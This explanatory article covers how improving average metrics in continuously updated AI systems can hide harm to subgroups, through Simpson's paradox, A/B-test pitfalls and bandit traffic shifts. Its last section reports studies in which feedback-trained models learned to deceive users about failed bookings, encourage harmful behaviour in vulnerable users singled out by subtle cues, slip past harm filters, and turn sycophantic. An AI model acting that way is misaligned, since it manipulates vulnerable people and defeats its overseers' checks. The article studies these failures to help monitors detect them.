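# Finding subgroups harmed by AI systems that keep learning while their average results improve

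## What it means for an average to hide harm in a system that keeps learning

Many AI products keep changing after release. The company behind a chatbot or a code-completion tool records what people do with it, trains the model further on those records, and gives the new version to the same people, whose use produces more records. A *continuously optimised system* is a deployed system whose operator repeatedly updates the model using data from the system's use. An *update* is one new version of the model released to users.

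Operators judge updates mainly by an *aggregate metric*, a single number averaged over all users or cases, such as accuracy or the share of answers that get a thumbs-up. That number can rise while the system gets worse for some users. The monitor, the person or team responsible for noticing this, has to work out who those users are, usually without a complaint to start from.

### The update cycle

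The cycle has five steps.

1. The operator serves a version of the model to users.
2. The system records what users do: they accept a suggestion, rephrase a question, click a thumb, leave.
3. The operator turns those records into a reward (a number that training pushes up) or a loss (a number that training pushes down).
4. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.
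5. The operator checks the new version and, if it passes, releases it, which starts the cycle again.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified example of turning behaviour into a reward, from a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit. The operator scores an accepted suggestion 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of being accepted, showing it scores 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, or *p* − 0.25. Training on this score therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it, even though nobody wrote that rule into the model.

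A continuously optimised system's update cycle can take hours or months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can ship a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. Shopify, which hosts online shops, runs a daily cycle for an agent that answers merchants' questions about their own stores. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight successive versions of a social chatbot at Meta between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports five major updates in just under a year to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The last of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one of its training rewards.

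A monitor has much less time to check a system that updates every five hours than one that updates monthly. Meta's tests of a new version ran for a week. With monthly releases, that leaves time for someone to break down the results and object. With an update every five hours, the same week spans more than thirty versions. The monitor then has to either judge each version on a few hours of data, in which a small group of users may hardly appear, or judge a run of updates together and work out afterwards which of them caused the harm.

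### How operators measure an update

The usual way to test a new version on real users is an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything else, including traits that nobody recorded. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the change in version caused the difference.

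Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of traffic and reported two averages. For "engagement breadth", they took the share of periods in the test week in which each user was active and averaged it over all users. For "engagement depth", they averaged the amount of use, but only over people who used the product at all. Someone who stops using the product entirely because of the new version therefore counts as a zero in breadth and is left out of depth. Seven of the eight versions raised both averages. Version 12 barely changed breadth (+0.05%) and lowered depth by 2.9%, and the team changed its training practice as a result. Averages can reveal some bad updates, but they are poor at revealing an update that is good for most people and bad for a few.

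Activity is also a *proxy metric*, something easy to record that stands in for the benefit wanted. Meta wanted good conversations and could record whether a user replied within ten minutes. Shopify scores conversations with an automated judge, which it calls "only a proxy", and checks whether the judge's scores match the direction of known wins and losses in past A/B tests. This check is sensible but tests only averages, so a judge could match the direction of every past test and still score conversations with one kind of merchant wrongly.

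That kind of merchant would be a *slice* (or subgroup), a subset of users or cases that share a describable property. People who write in Portuguese form a slice, as do people in their first week with the product. The property has to be describable so that the monitor can find the same group in the next update's data.

### The arithmetic of a hidden loss

Suppose that every user belongs to exactly one slice, that slice *k* makes up a share $w_k$ of all users, and that the update changes the slice's average score by $d_k$. If the shares stay the same, the change in the aggregate metric is

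$$\Delta = \sum_k w_k d_k .$$

If an update raises results by 1 point for 98% of users and lowers them by 20 points for the other 2%, the average changes by 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−20) = 0.98 − 0.40 = +0.58. An operator who sees only the average cannot tell this update from one that gives everybody 0.58 points. The 2% could lose up to 49 points each before the average stopped rising. This limit rises as the harmed group shrinks, reaching 99 points each for a group of 1%.

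The people who lose can also be the majority. Spotify's glossary for experimenters gives an example of a change with an overall effect of +1%, made up of +5% for new users and −0.2% for long-standing ones. These figures are consistent only if new users are about 23% of the total, so the change leaves the other 77% slightly worse off on average.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows most clearly how far slices help. An A/B test never shows the same person under both versions, so it cannot count the individuals an update harmed. Suppose half of users come back under the old version and half under the new. The update may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who would have left and driven away every user who would have stayed. The harmed share could be anything from 0 to 50%, and more data of this kind cannot narrow that range. Relevant recorded characteristics can. Suppose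 the users fall into two equal slices, and the return rate drops from 90% to 50% in one and rises from 10% to 50% in the other. The overall rate is still 50% under both versions, but Kallus's formulas now put the harmed share between 20% and 30%.

There is decent evidence that gains and losses cancel in practice. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) measured how unequally activity was spread across users in thousands of A/B tests at LinkedIn. Changes with no detectable effect on average activity often made it more or less unequal, which means some users became more active and others less. The teams behind the tests had often not intended this.

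Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave successive OpenAI models 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if the chance of a right answer moved by at least 20 percentage points and the shift passed a statistical test. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score on a hard mathematics set rose by 7.3 points, with 17% of questions reliably better and 6% reliably worse. On an instruction-following set, the score rose by 1.9 points while 8.3% of questions got worse. When they shuffled the version labels at random a thousand times, the same procedure found no changed questions, so noise is not a plausible explanation. These results suggest that an improved average commonly hides losses on some questions, but because the study tracked questions rather than users, it leaves open whether the losses would fall repeatedly on the same people.

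### Four situations that look alike

"The update left some users behind" can mean several things, which need different responses. The scores below are invented, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| What happens | The slice | Everyone else | Harm from the update? | Comparison that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slice gains less than others | 80 → 81 | 80 → 84 | No | The slice's gain against other slices' gains |
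| The slice gets worse | 80 → 60 | 80 → 81 | Yes | Old version against new, within the slice |
| The slice did badly before and still does | 55 → 55 | 80 → 81 | No | The slice against others, under one version |
| Every slice gets worse while the total improves | 60 → 58 | 90 → 88 | Yes, to everyone | Old version against new, within every slice |

A group can gain less than another without being harmed. LinkedIn's instant job alerts made both well-connected and poorly connected members more active, but the poorly connected gained more, so the well-connected fell behind only in relative terms. Gaps between groups are worth tracking for fairness, but they are a poor detector of harm. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) cites earlier work on census data in which more training data raised overall accuracy while disparities between groups could grow, and a disparity can grow even when every group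 improves. The spread measure that Saint-Jacques and colleagues used has the same weakness, and it also shows inequality falling if an update hurts only the most active users.

The central case is a subgroup whose results get worse, which can happen because of an update meant as a repair. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a model for predicting health insurance coverage that had lost accuracy for one subgroup. Retraining the model for everyone helped that subgroup but lowered performance for another, which the original model had served better. A second update, applied only to the subgroup that had lost accuracy, helped it about as much and left everyone else's predictions unchanged.

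To show a loss of this kind, a monitor has to compare the old and new versions within the slice over the same period, because a score that falls from March to April may only reflect a change in the users or the world. One way is to split an A/B test's results by slice. Where answers can be checked as right or wrong, another is to run the same cases through both versions and count those that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026) call these cases negative flips in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. Among small open models, they found that the old model's low confidence did not fully account for the flips, so it is not enough to watch only the cases where the old model was unsure.

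One run per case is also too few when a model's answers vary. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study in which single runs missed 42% of the questions that had really changed and flagged 25% of those that had not. The choice of score can also hide harm. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 under marking that is lenient about surface formatting. A person reading the answers might notice nothing, but a customer's software could break if it needs the exact format, and the lenient score cannot show harm to that slice of customers.

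A system may have served a subgroup badly all along. If speech recognition never worked for a certain accent, comparing the old version with the new one shows no change, and withdrawing the update would not help those speakers. The failure may be more serious than anything the update did, and the operator may well owe them a fix, but finding it requires comparing subgroups under a single version.

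The average can improve even while results get worse for every subgroup. This can happen when the subgroups' shares of the total change, for instance when easy cases become a larger part of it. If the shares stay fixed, the formula above rules this out, because a weighted sum of losses is a loss.

### Choose, search, test

The first of a monitor's three tasks is to choose which subgroups to watch before the update goes out. Comparing the old and new versions of the system within a subgroup is simple once someone has named it, but a list made in advance includes only the subgroups people thought of. For example, LinkedIn's reviewers repeatedly found that the strength of a member's network affected how much value the member got from the site, but network strength is not a legally protected category and a standard fairness audit would be unlikely to include it.

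The monitor also has to search the data for subgroups that nobody listed. In a large enough set of subgroups, some will look worse by chance, so the monitor must then test whether an apparent loss is real. If it checks 40 subgroups after each update, and each check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a harmless update sets off two false alarms on average. With one such update a week, that is about a hundred false alarms a year.

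## When the total and every subgroup disagree: Simpson's paradox in live systems

A monitor comparing two versions of a system may find that performance fell in every slice while the aggregate metric rose, and both results can be correct. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*, after Edward Simpson, who analysed it in 1951. In a *Simpson's reversal*, every slice changes in one direction and the total changes in the other.

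### How a total can rise while every slice falls

Suppose an assistant handles two kinds of request, routine and hard, and its operator releases an update.

| | Share before | Success before | Share after | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 50% | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| Hard requests | 50% | 60% | 20% | 55% |
| Total | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81.4% |

Success fell by 2 points on routine requests and by 5 points on hard ones, yet the total rose by 6.4 points because of a *mix shift*, a change in each slice's share of all requests. Routine requests, which succeed more often, grew from half to four fifths.

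A monitor can separate the mix shift from the change in quality in two steps. It first keeps the old success rates and changes only the shares. The total becomes 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%, so the *mix effect* is 9.0 points above the old 75%. It then keeps the new shares and switches to the new success rates. The total drops from 84% to 81.4%, so the *within-slice effect* is −2.6 points. The two effects add up to the 6.4-point rise in the total.

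In general, if slice *k* has share $w_k$ and success rate $r_k$ before the update, and $w'_k$ and $r'_k$ after it, the total $T$ changes by

$$T' - T = \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\, r_k + \sum_k w'_k\, (r'_k - r_k).$$

The first sum is the mix effect and the second is the within-slice effect. If the shares stay the same, the first sum is zero.

The figures depend on the order of the steps. Changing the success rates first, while the shares are still 50/50, gives a within-slice effect of −3.5 points and a mix effect of +9.9. Both splits are valid, but a monitor who alternates between them will see changes between updates that come only from switching the order.

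A reversal also requires large differences between slices. A total always lies between its lowest and highest slice rates, so the new total can beat the old one only if the best slice after the update does better than the worst slice before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* makes a similar observation about a medical example. Treatment is associated with better recovery among both men and women, but untreated men still recover more often than treated women (57% against 44%), so the association can vanish in the total. The assistant's slice rates differ enough that its total passes 75% once routine requests exceed about 61% of traffic.

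Gaps of this size exist in real products. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often software projects accepted code changes written by AI agents. The rate ranged from 84.0% for routine chores to 55.4% for performance work, with documentation at 82.1% and new features at 66.1%. If a tenth of an agent's work moved from features to documentation, its overall acceptance rate would rise by 1.6 points even if its code got no better.

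### Cases from medicine and machine learning

The best-known medical case compares open surgery for kidney stones with removal through a small puncture. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) gives the counts.

| | Open surgery | Removal through a puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
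| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better on both small and large kidney stones, but worse overall. Doctors tended to choose it for the harder cases, so 75% of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with 23% of the others.

*Standardisation* removes this difference by giving both treatments the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones. If both treatments had that share, open surgery would succeed in 0.51 × 93 + 0.49 × 73 = 83.2% of cases and the puncture method in 78.2%. The overall comparison now agrees with the comparison for each stone size.

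A recent machine-learning case comes from *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026), which examined co-authorship and acceptance in code changes proposed by AI coding agents. The association between the two pointed one way when the study pooled all the agents and the opposite way within individual agents. The study attributes the reversal to agent identity and relies on the results for each agent.

Recommender systems have a related problem that matters more when a system learns from its own use. People mostly rate what the existing system shows them, so the ratings over-represent the items it recommends most. Jadidinejad and colleagues tested 104 versions of recommendation models on such ratings. In the standard test on data from Yahoo's music service, one model scored 0.270 and another 0.266, on a measure that rewards placing liked items near the top of a list. But on 995 of the 1,000 items, which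 accounted for 92% of the ratings, the second model scored higher (0.250 against 0.218). The first model came out ahead overall because it scored 0.622 on the other five items, which were heavily rated, while the second scored 0.330.

Each model wins one slice, so this is not a full Simpson's reversal, but there is still good evidence that the total was misleading. Of the users, 5,400 had also rated items picked at random, which the existing system had not influenced. On those ratings, the model that had won on the 995 items scored higher, 0.172 to 0.169. The margin is small, but the wider pattern supports it. When Jadidinejad and colleagues weighted the two slices by their shares of the ratings, their ranking of all 104 models correlated better with the random-item ranking (0.71, against 0.62 for the standard test). The correction made no clear difference when they scored only the top 10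 or 20 items.

### When the traffic split changes during a test

Operators usually give a new version to a small share of users first, look for serious faults and then increase the share, a practice called *ramp-up*. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook, Frasca and colleagues, 2009) draws on experiments at Microsoft to warn that ramp-up makes it easy to choose the worse version. In its simplified example, a site with a million visitors a day gives the new version to 1% of them on Friday and 50% on Saturday. The figures show how many visitors converted, meaning they did what the site wanted, such as buying something.

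| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | 20,000 of 990,000 (2.02%) | 230 of 10,000 (2.30%) |
| Saturday | 5,000 of 500,000 (1.00%) | 6,000 of 500,000 (1.20%) |
| Both days | 25,000 of 1,490,000 (1.68%) | 6,230 of 510,000 (1.22%) |

The new version did better on each day but worse overall. Both versions did worse on Saturday, which supplied 98% of the new version's visitors but only 34% of the old version's. Since each day had a million visitors, a fair comparison weights the days equally, and the new version then leads by 1.75% to 1.51%. Here the reversal would have hidden a good update. If both versions had done better on Saturday, the same schedule could have made a harmful update look good.

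A *bandit algorithm* changes the split automatically by moving traffic towards whichever version seems to perform best. In Thompson sampling, a common kind of bandit, a version's share of traffic is the current estimated probability that it is the best. This causes problems when results rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the versions. If one version has most of the traffic during a good period, that period raises its running average more than the others'. The algorithm then sends it even more traffic, and too few people get the other versions to show that their results have improved too.

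Fiez, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Best of Three Worlds*, observed this in a live experiment at Amazon. They used Thompson sampling for half the traffic. For the other half, they used a method that split traffic equally between the options and dropped an option only once the evidence against it was strong. The second method dropped one option as inferior after two weeks, but Thompson sampling was sending nearly all its traffic to that option by the end of the experiment. Results for the other options improved from about day 30, when Thompson sampling was showing them to few people. They chose this experiment from dozens, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

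Changing the split between versions can also hurt a particular subgroup. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) simulated a fantasy football site where a new page worked better for frequent visitors and the old page worked better for infrequent ones. Frequent visitors tended to arrive earlier in the week, so Thompson sampling usually favored the new page based on their responses and then showed it to the infrequent visitors who arrived later. In 267 of 300 simulations, it produced fewer sign-ups than a plain A/B test. The simulation's design made this outcome likely, but early users differ from late ones in many real products.

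Fiez and colleagues propose weighting each day's success rate by that day's total traffic across all versions. Every version then has the same weights, so one that leads every day also leads overall. The drawback is that a version's overall rate can be noisy, because if only a few people saw it on a busy day, their results still carry that day's full weight.

Frequent updates raise the same problem when an operator compares each version with the one before it. Cursor releases updates so often that successive versions may serve programmers in different time zones.

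### What random assignment rules out

If the operator keeps the split fixed throughout an A/B test and defines slices by something settled before assignment, such as each user's language, the share of Portuguese speakers can differ between the two groups only by chance. Apart from chance, the mix effect is zero, so there can be no reversal across those slices.

Chance can still produce unbalanced groups when a test covers few people or cases. *Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025) describes a test of a new ad recommendation algorithm on a small number of campaigns. People from a segment with low conversion rates were more likely to get the new algorithm, so overall conversion looked similar in the two groups even though the new algorithm did better within segments.

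An average can hide a harmed slice even when the slices' shares are equal, or when they cannot change, as in a fixed set of test questions. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three language models to show less gender bias and tested them before and after on questions about nine attributes, including age, religion and disability. Half the questions gave too little information for an answer, so the correct response was "unknown" or an equivalent. Overall accuracy improved for most attributes, but accuracy on the questions about physical appearance that gave too little information fell significantly in all three models. The aggregate results hid this loss, though no reversal occurred.

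### When the update changes what people ask

A reversal can appear even in a perfectly run A/B test. Random assignment decides which version people get, but an update can still change the mix of requests they make afterward.

In the assistant example, suppose equal numbers of users have the old and new versions. Those on the old version make 2,000 routine and 2,000 hard requests. Those on the new version also make 2,000 routine requests, but only 500 hard ones because they find it less useful for hard problems. Their requests are now 80% routine and 20% hard. At the success rates in the first table, the new version succeeds on 81.4% of requests, compared with 75% for the old version, but the number of successful requests falls from 3,000 to 2,035. The success rate rose partly because users made fewer of the requests that were most likely to fail.

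The same thing happens if an update drives people with hard requests away from the product altogether, because they no longer contribute data.

To guard against this, a monitor can divide by something the update cannot change, such as the number of users originally assigned to each version. When the two groups are the same size, successes per assigned user fall by 32%, even as successes per request rise. Meta's "engagement breadth" has the same advantage. The monitor can also group users by what they asked before the test, so that a user who used to bring hard problems stays in that subgroup after they stop bringing them.

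A fall in requests does not prove harm. If a problem that used to take three attempts takes one with the new version, users will make fewer requests and be better off. The monitor needs evidence about why requests fell, such as whether users found what they wanted or took the problem elsewhere.

### Why the numbers cannot settle when to split

Subgroup results are not always more trustworthy than totals. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) argues that choosing between them requires knowing how the data arose, and that no statistic calculated from the table can replace that knowledge. He uses this invented example of recovery among 80 patients.

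| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Men recover more often than women with or without the drug, and they are also more likely to take it, which makes the drug look good in the total. Since the drug cannot change a patient's sex, comparing men with men and women with women gives the better estimate, and in those comparisons the drug appears harmful.

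The same numbers could support the opposite decision if the first two rows were labeled "low blood pressure" and "high blood pressure", measured after treatment. If the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, comparing patients with equal blood pressure leaves out part of its benefit. As long as nothing else influenced both who took the drug and who recovered, the total correctly shows that the drug helps.

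A monitor could make this mistake by splitting conversations by length. Let the columns be the old and new versions of a support chatbot, with 40 requests each, and let the rows be short and long conversations. The new version uses short conversations for 20 requests that would have taken long ones before. It succeeds on 11 of them, compared with 7 for the old version, and the results for the other 20 requests stay the same. The requests that moved are harder than those that were already short, so the success rate for short conversations falls from 70% to 60%. They are also easier than those that remain long, so the rate for long conversations falls from 30% to 20%. Both groups look worse even though the chatbot solves four more requests overall, possibly without failing on any that it used to solve.

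A drop in every slice is therefore evidence of harm only if the slices contain comparable people or requests under both versions. Pearl states that an action that helps every subgroup must help the whole population, provided that it does not change the subgroups' shares. The same holds for harm. The chatbot update does not meet this condition because it moved requests from one slice to the other.

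Pearl's general rule for deciding whether to split, the *back-door criterion*, has two parts. The property must not be a consequence of the treatment, and splitting by it must remove every misleading link between treatment and outcome, such as a common cause. A properly randomised test has no such links because only chance decides who gets which version, so the first part is enough. A comparison of March with April can have them. For example, a school holiday could change both the users and the difficulty of their requests just as the new version arrives.

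In comparisons without random assignment, splitting the data by a property can mislead even if the property existed before the update. Pearl describes cases in which two hidden causes both affect a property, while one also affects who gets the treatment and the other affects the outcome. Splitting by that property creates a false link between treatment and outcome. He also shows that a result can reverse repeatedly as an analyst splits by more properties. A monitor therefore cannot settle a disagreement by splitting the data more and more finely and trusting the last result.

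### A checking procedure

When the total and the slices disagree, a monitor can work through four checks.

1. **Compare the shares.** Calculate each slice's share under the old and new versions, once as a share of assigned users and once as a share of requests. If the shares of users differ by more than chance would explain, something may be wrong with the assignment. If only the shares of requests differ, the update may have changed what people do, and the monitor should find out why before interpreting the success rates.

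2. **Standardise to fixed weights.** Apply one set of shares to both versions. With the assistant's original 50/50 mix, the old version scores 75% and the new one 71.5%, so the apparent gain becomes a loss. The choice of weights affects the size of the loss but not its direction, because both slices fell. It would matter more if routine requests had gained 2 points and hard ones had lost 5: the total would fall by 1.5 points at 50/50 but rise by 0.6 at 80/20. The monitor should therefore fix the weights before seeing the results and report the slices next to the standardised total.

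3. **Stratify by time.** Compare the versions within each day, or within each period when the traffic split stayed the same, and then combine the periods using the same weights for both. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog discusses a simpler option, which is to use only people assigned during the last period of a ramp-up. That works if the period is long enough to cover the weekly cycle. It can still under-represent frequent users, because many of them will have joined the test earlier.

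4. **Split only on properties the update could not have changed.** Language at sign-up or the type of request a user made in the month before the test will usually do. Conversation length, satisfaction and the number of follow-up questions will not, because they depend on the version's answers. Even the topic of a user's first message can change during a long test, once people have learned what the new version does badly. If software assigns requests to slices, the monitor should use the same version of that software for both sides of the comparison, or a change in its labels could pass for a change in the mix.

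## How learning from user feedback can harm a minority while ratings rise

The losses described so far were mostly side effects of training a model to do better on average. Training on users' ratings can cause harm more directly. If some users give a thumbs-up to answers that are bad for them, and the model can recognise those users, training pushes it to give them bad answers while everyone else still gets good ones.

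### Why treating users differently pays

Suppose people use a chatbot to talk through their problems. It can give a sound reply or a harmful one that encourages whatever the user is tempted to do. The table shows hypothetical probabilities of a thumbs-up.

| | Sound reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Most users (98%) | 80% | 10% |
| Users who reward harmful replies (2%) | 40% | 90% |

A model that cannot tell these users apart gets the best ratings by giving everyone the sound reply, which earns a thumbs-up 79.2% of the time. If it can tell them apart, it gets better ratings by giving the 2% the harmful reply. This raises the overall rate to 80.2%, so the operator sees a one-point gain.

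Splitting the ratings by slice would not expose the harm, because the thumbs-up rate among the 2% rises from 40% to 90%. The slice that the update hurts looks like the one it helps most. Even a monitor who knows which users to look at needs a measure of benefit other than their ratings.

The harmful reply gains 50 points with a user who rewards it and loses 70 with anyone else, so it gains points on average only if the chance that the user is one of the 2% exceeds 70/120, or 58%. To raise that chance from 2% to 58%, the model needs a clue that is about 69 times as common among these users as among the rest. A vague hint in one message will rarely be that strong, but a stored profile or a long conversation might be.

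### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces this behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model replied to simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated the conversations from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They then trained the model to be more likely to give replies like the top ones and less likely to give replies like the bottom ones. They repeated the process with each newly trained model until the ratings stopped rising.

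They ran the experiment in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a temptation, such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, which the user cannot see | Claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
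| Politics | A user's question reveals a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In the main runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which appeared or grew within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, the trained model praised a pharmacist's plan to take medication from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets, and suggested how to avoid being noticed. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under this training.

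Williams and colleagues also ran a more realistic version of the therapy setting, in which only some users rewarded harmful replies. They call these users *gameable*. Each user's stored profile described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot if they were gameable, and as independent otherwise. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the vast majority of users appropriate advice. It gave different replies to two users whose profiles were almost identical except for those character traits.

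A profile that calls someone gullible is a very strong clue, so Williams and colleagues also tried other clues, with half the users gameable. In one test, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original profiles. A model can therefore pick out its targets by a property that nobody monitoring it would list as a vulnerability.

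In another test, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer the kind of user from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Williams and colleagues expect these figures to depend on the share of gameable users. If only 2% were gameable and the clues were this weak, the arithmetic above suggests that targeting would raise the expected rating much less often.

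### Why safety data, filters and benchmarks fell short

Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Filtering worked better. Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training, which often reduced the bad behaviour. In the booking setting, though, filtering changed the form of the harm. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead gave users reasons not to book, such as bad weather at the destination. The filter missed much of this, even though it had been told that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

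Standard benchmarks were even less useful. Williams and colleagues used two tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the truth, and one of toxic language. When 2% of the users in training were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, probably because the benchmark questions did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data made some models score better than the original on these benchmarks, but they still behaved harmfully in therapy conversations.

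Reading conversations like those used in training revealed more. A language model acting as a judge could recognise open encouragement of theft or extremism but often missed subtler steering. An outside auditor usually cannot run this check because it requires the operator's own conversations.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers set up the gameable ones to reward harmful replies, so the results don't show how many real people would do the same. Some of the situations were artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed. Williams and colleagues argue that a test with real users would be expensive and ethically difficult, and that their results matter as long as a small share of users gives feedback like this. That seems right about the mechanism, but they chose the 2% figure for the experiment and did not estimate it from real users.

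### Evidence from later studies and real clicks

A minority's feedback could also change how a model treats everybody. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on conversations between an AI therapist and simulated users, some of whom expressed what the researchers call biased thoughts. On a separate test, the model's deception rate was 27.9% after training with no biased users, 30.5% with 10% biased users, 28.8% with 20% and 33.5% with 50%. The rate seems to rise when biased users are common, but the fall between 10% and 20% suggests that the differences at low shares could be noise. On a different test, training with 5% biased users was enough to lower one honesty score by a few points. Hu and colleagues name a study with real users as the natural next step.

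Some of the best evidence about real users comes from Meta, which tried training its assistant to attract "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts whether a reply will get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, giving hearts a moderate weight raised them by 9.7%, while automated helpfulness scores fell by 4%. A heavier weight raised hearts by 28%, and helpfulness scores fell by 16%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

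The heavily trained version also wrote "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so training rewarded farewells, and the model sometimes wrote them before the user had finished the conversation.

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase is 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The reward contains very little information about people who never click. The assistant could become less useful to them without the number of hearts falling, and the helpfulness scores suggest this might have happened. Han and colleagues did not measure harm to any particular group, so their study confirms that training on clicks works and has side effects, but not that it targets vulnerable people.

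When Nie and colleagues tried to predict thumbs-up clicks for Meta's social chatbot, they found that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could therefore score well by using the kind of request rather than the quality of the reply. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the predictor learned to score long answers above useful questions. After the failed version 12, the team stopped training the chatbot directly on these predictions and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies.

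### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o that had done well in its A/B test, but three days later the company began withdrawing it.

OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and the people in the small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the user data over the testers' impressions.

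For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. Four said that people in the test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the new version too readily prolonged conversations and validated users with over-the-top language. Users complained about absurd flattery almost immediately after the release. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day.

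This is strong evidence that an update can raise average approval and still make a model more sycophantic. It is much weaker evidence of harm to a subgroup. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of these people went to hospital and three died. But the April version was in general use for only a few days, and OpenAI's leaders had started receiving worrying emails in March, before that update. The version OpenAI restored was also from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic.

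Sycophantic models may well have contributed to some of these crises. The reports do not show how many the April update caused, if any, because neither OpenAI nor the New York Times compared the old and new versions among already vulnerable people. According to OpenAI, a California court has since coordinated mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding, which may reveal more about individual cases.

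OpenAI later estimated how many of its users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures.

| What OpenAI counted | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
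| Signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures describe people using ChatGPT in October 2025, when GPT-5 had already replaced GPT-4o as the default. They include anyone who showed signs of distress or attachment, whatever the cause, so they are not estimates of how many people ChatGPT harmed. The categories overlap, so the percentages should not be added. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

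Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate that 0.07% would be about 560,000 people. In an A/B test with 100,000 users, the same share would be about 70 people, too few for even serious harm to them to show in the average. The number of people at risk may also be much larger than the number showing signs in any one week. Mental health professionals told the New York Times that people prone to delusional thinking are among the most vulnerable, and that studies estimate they make up 5% to 15% of the population.

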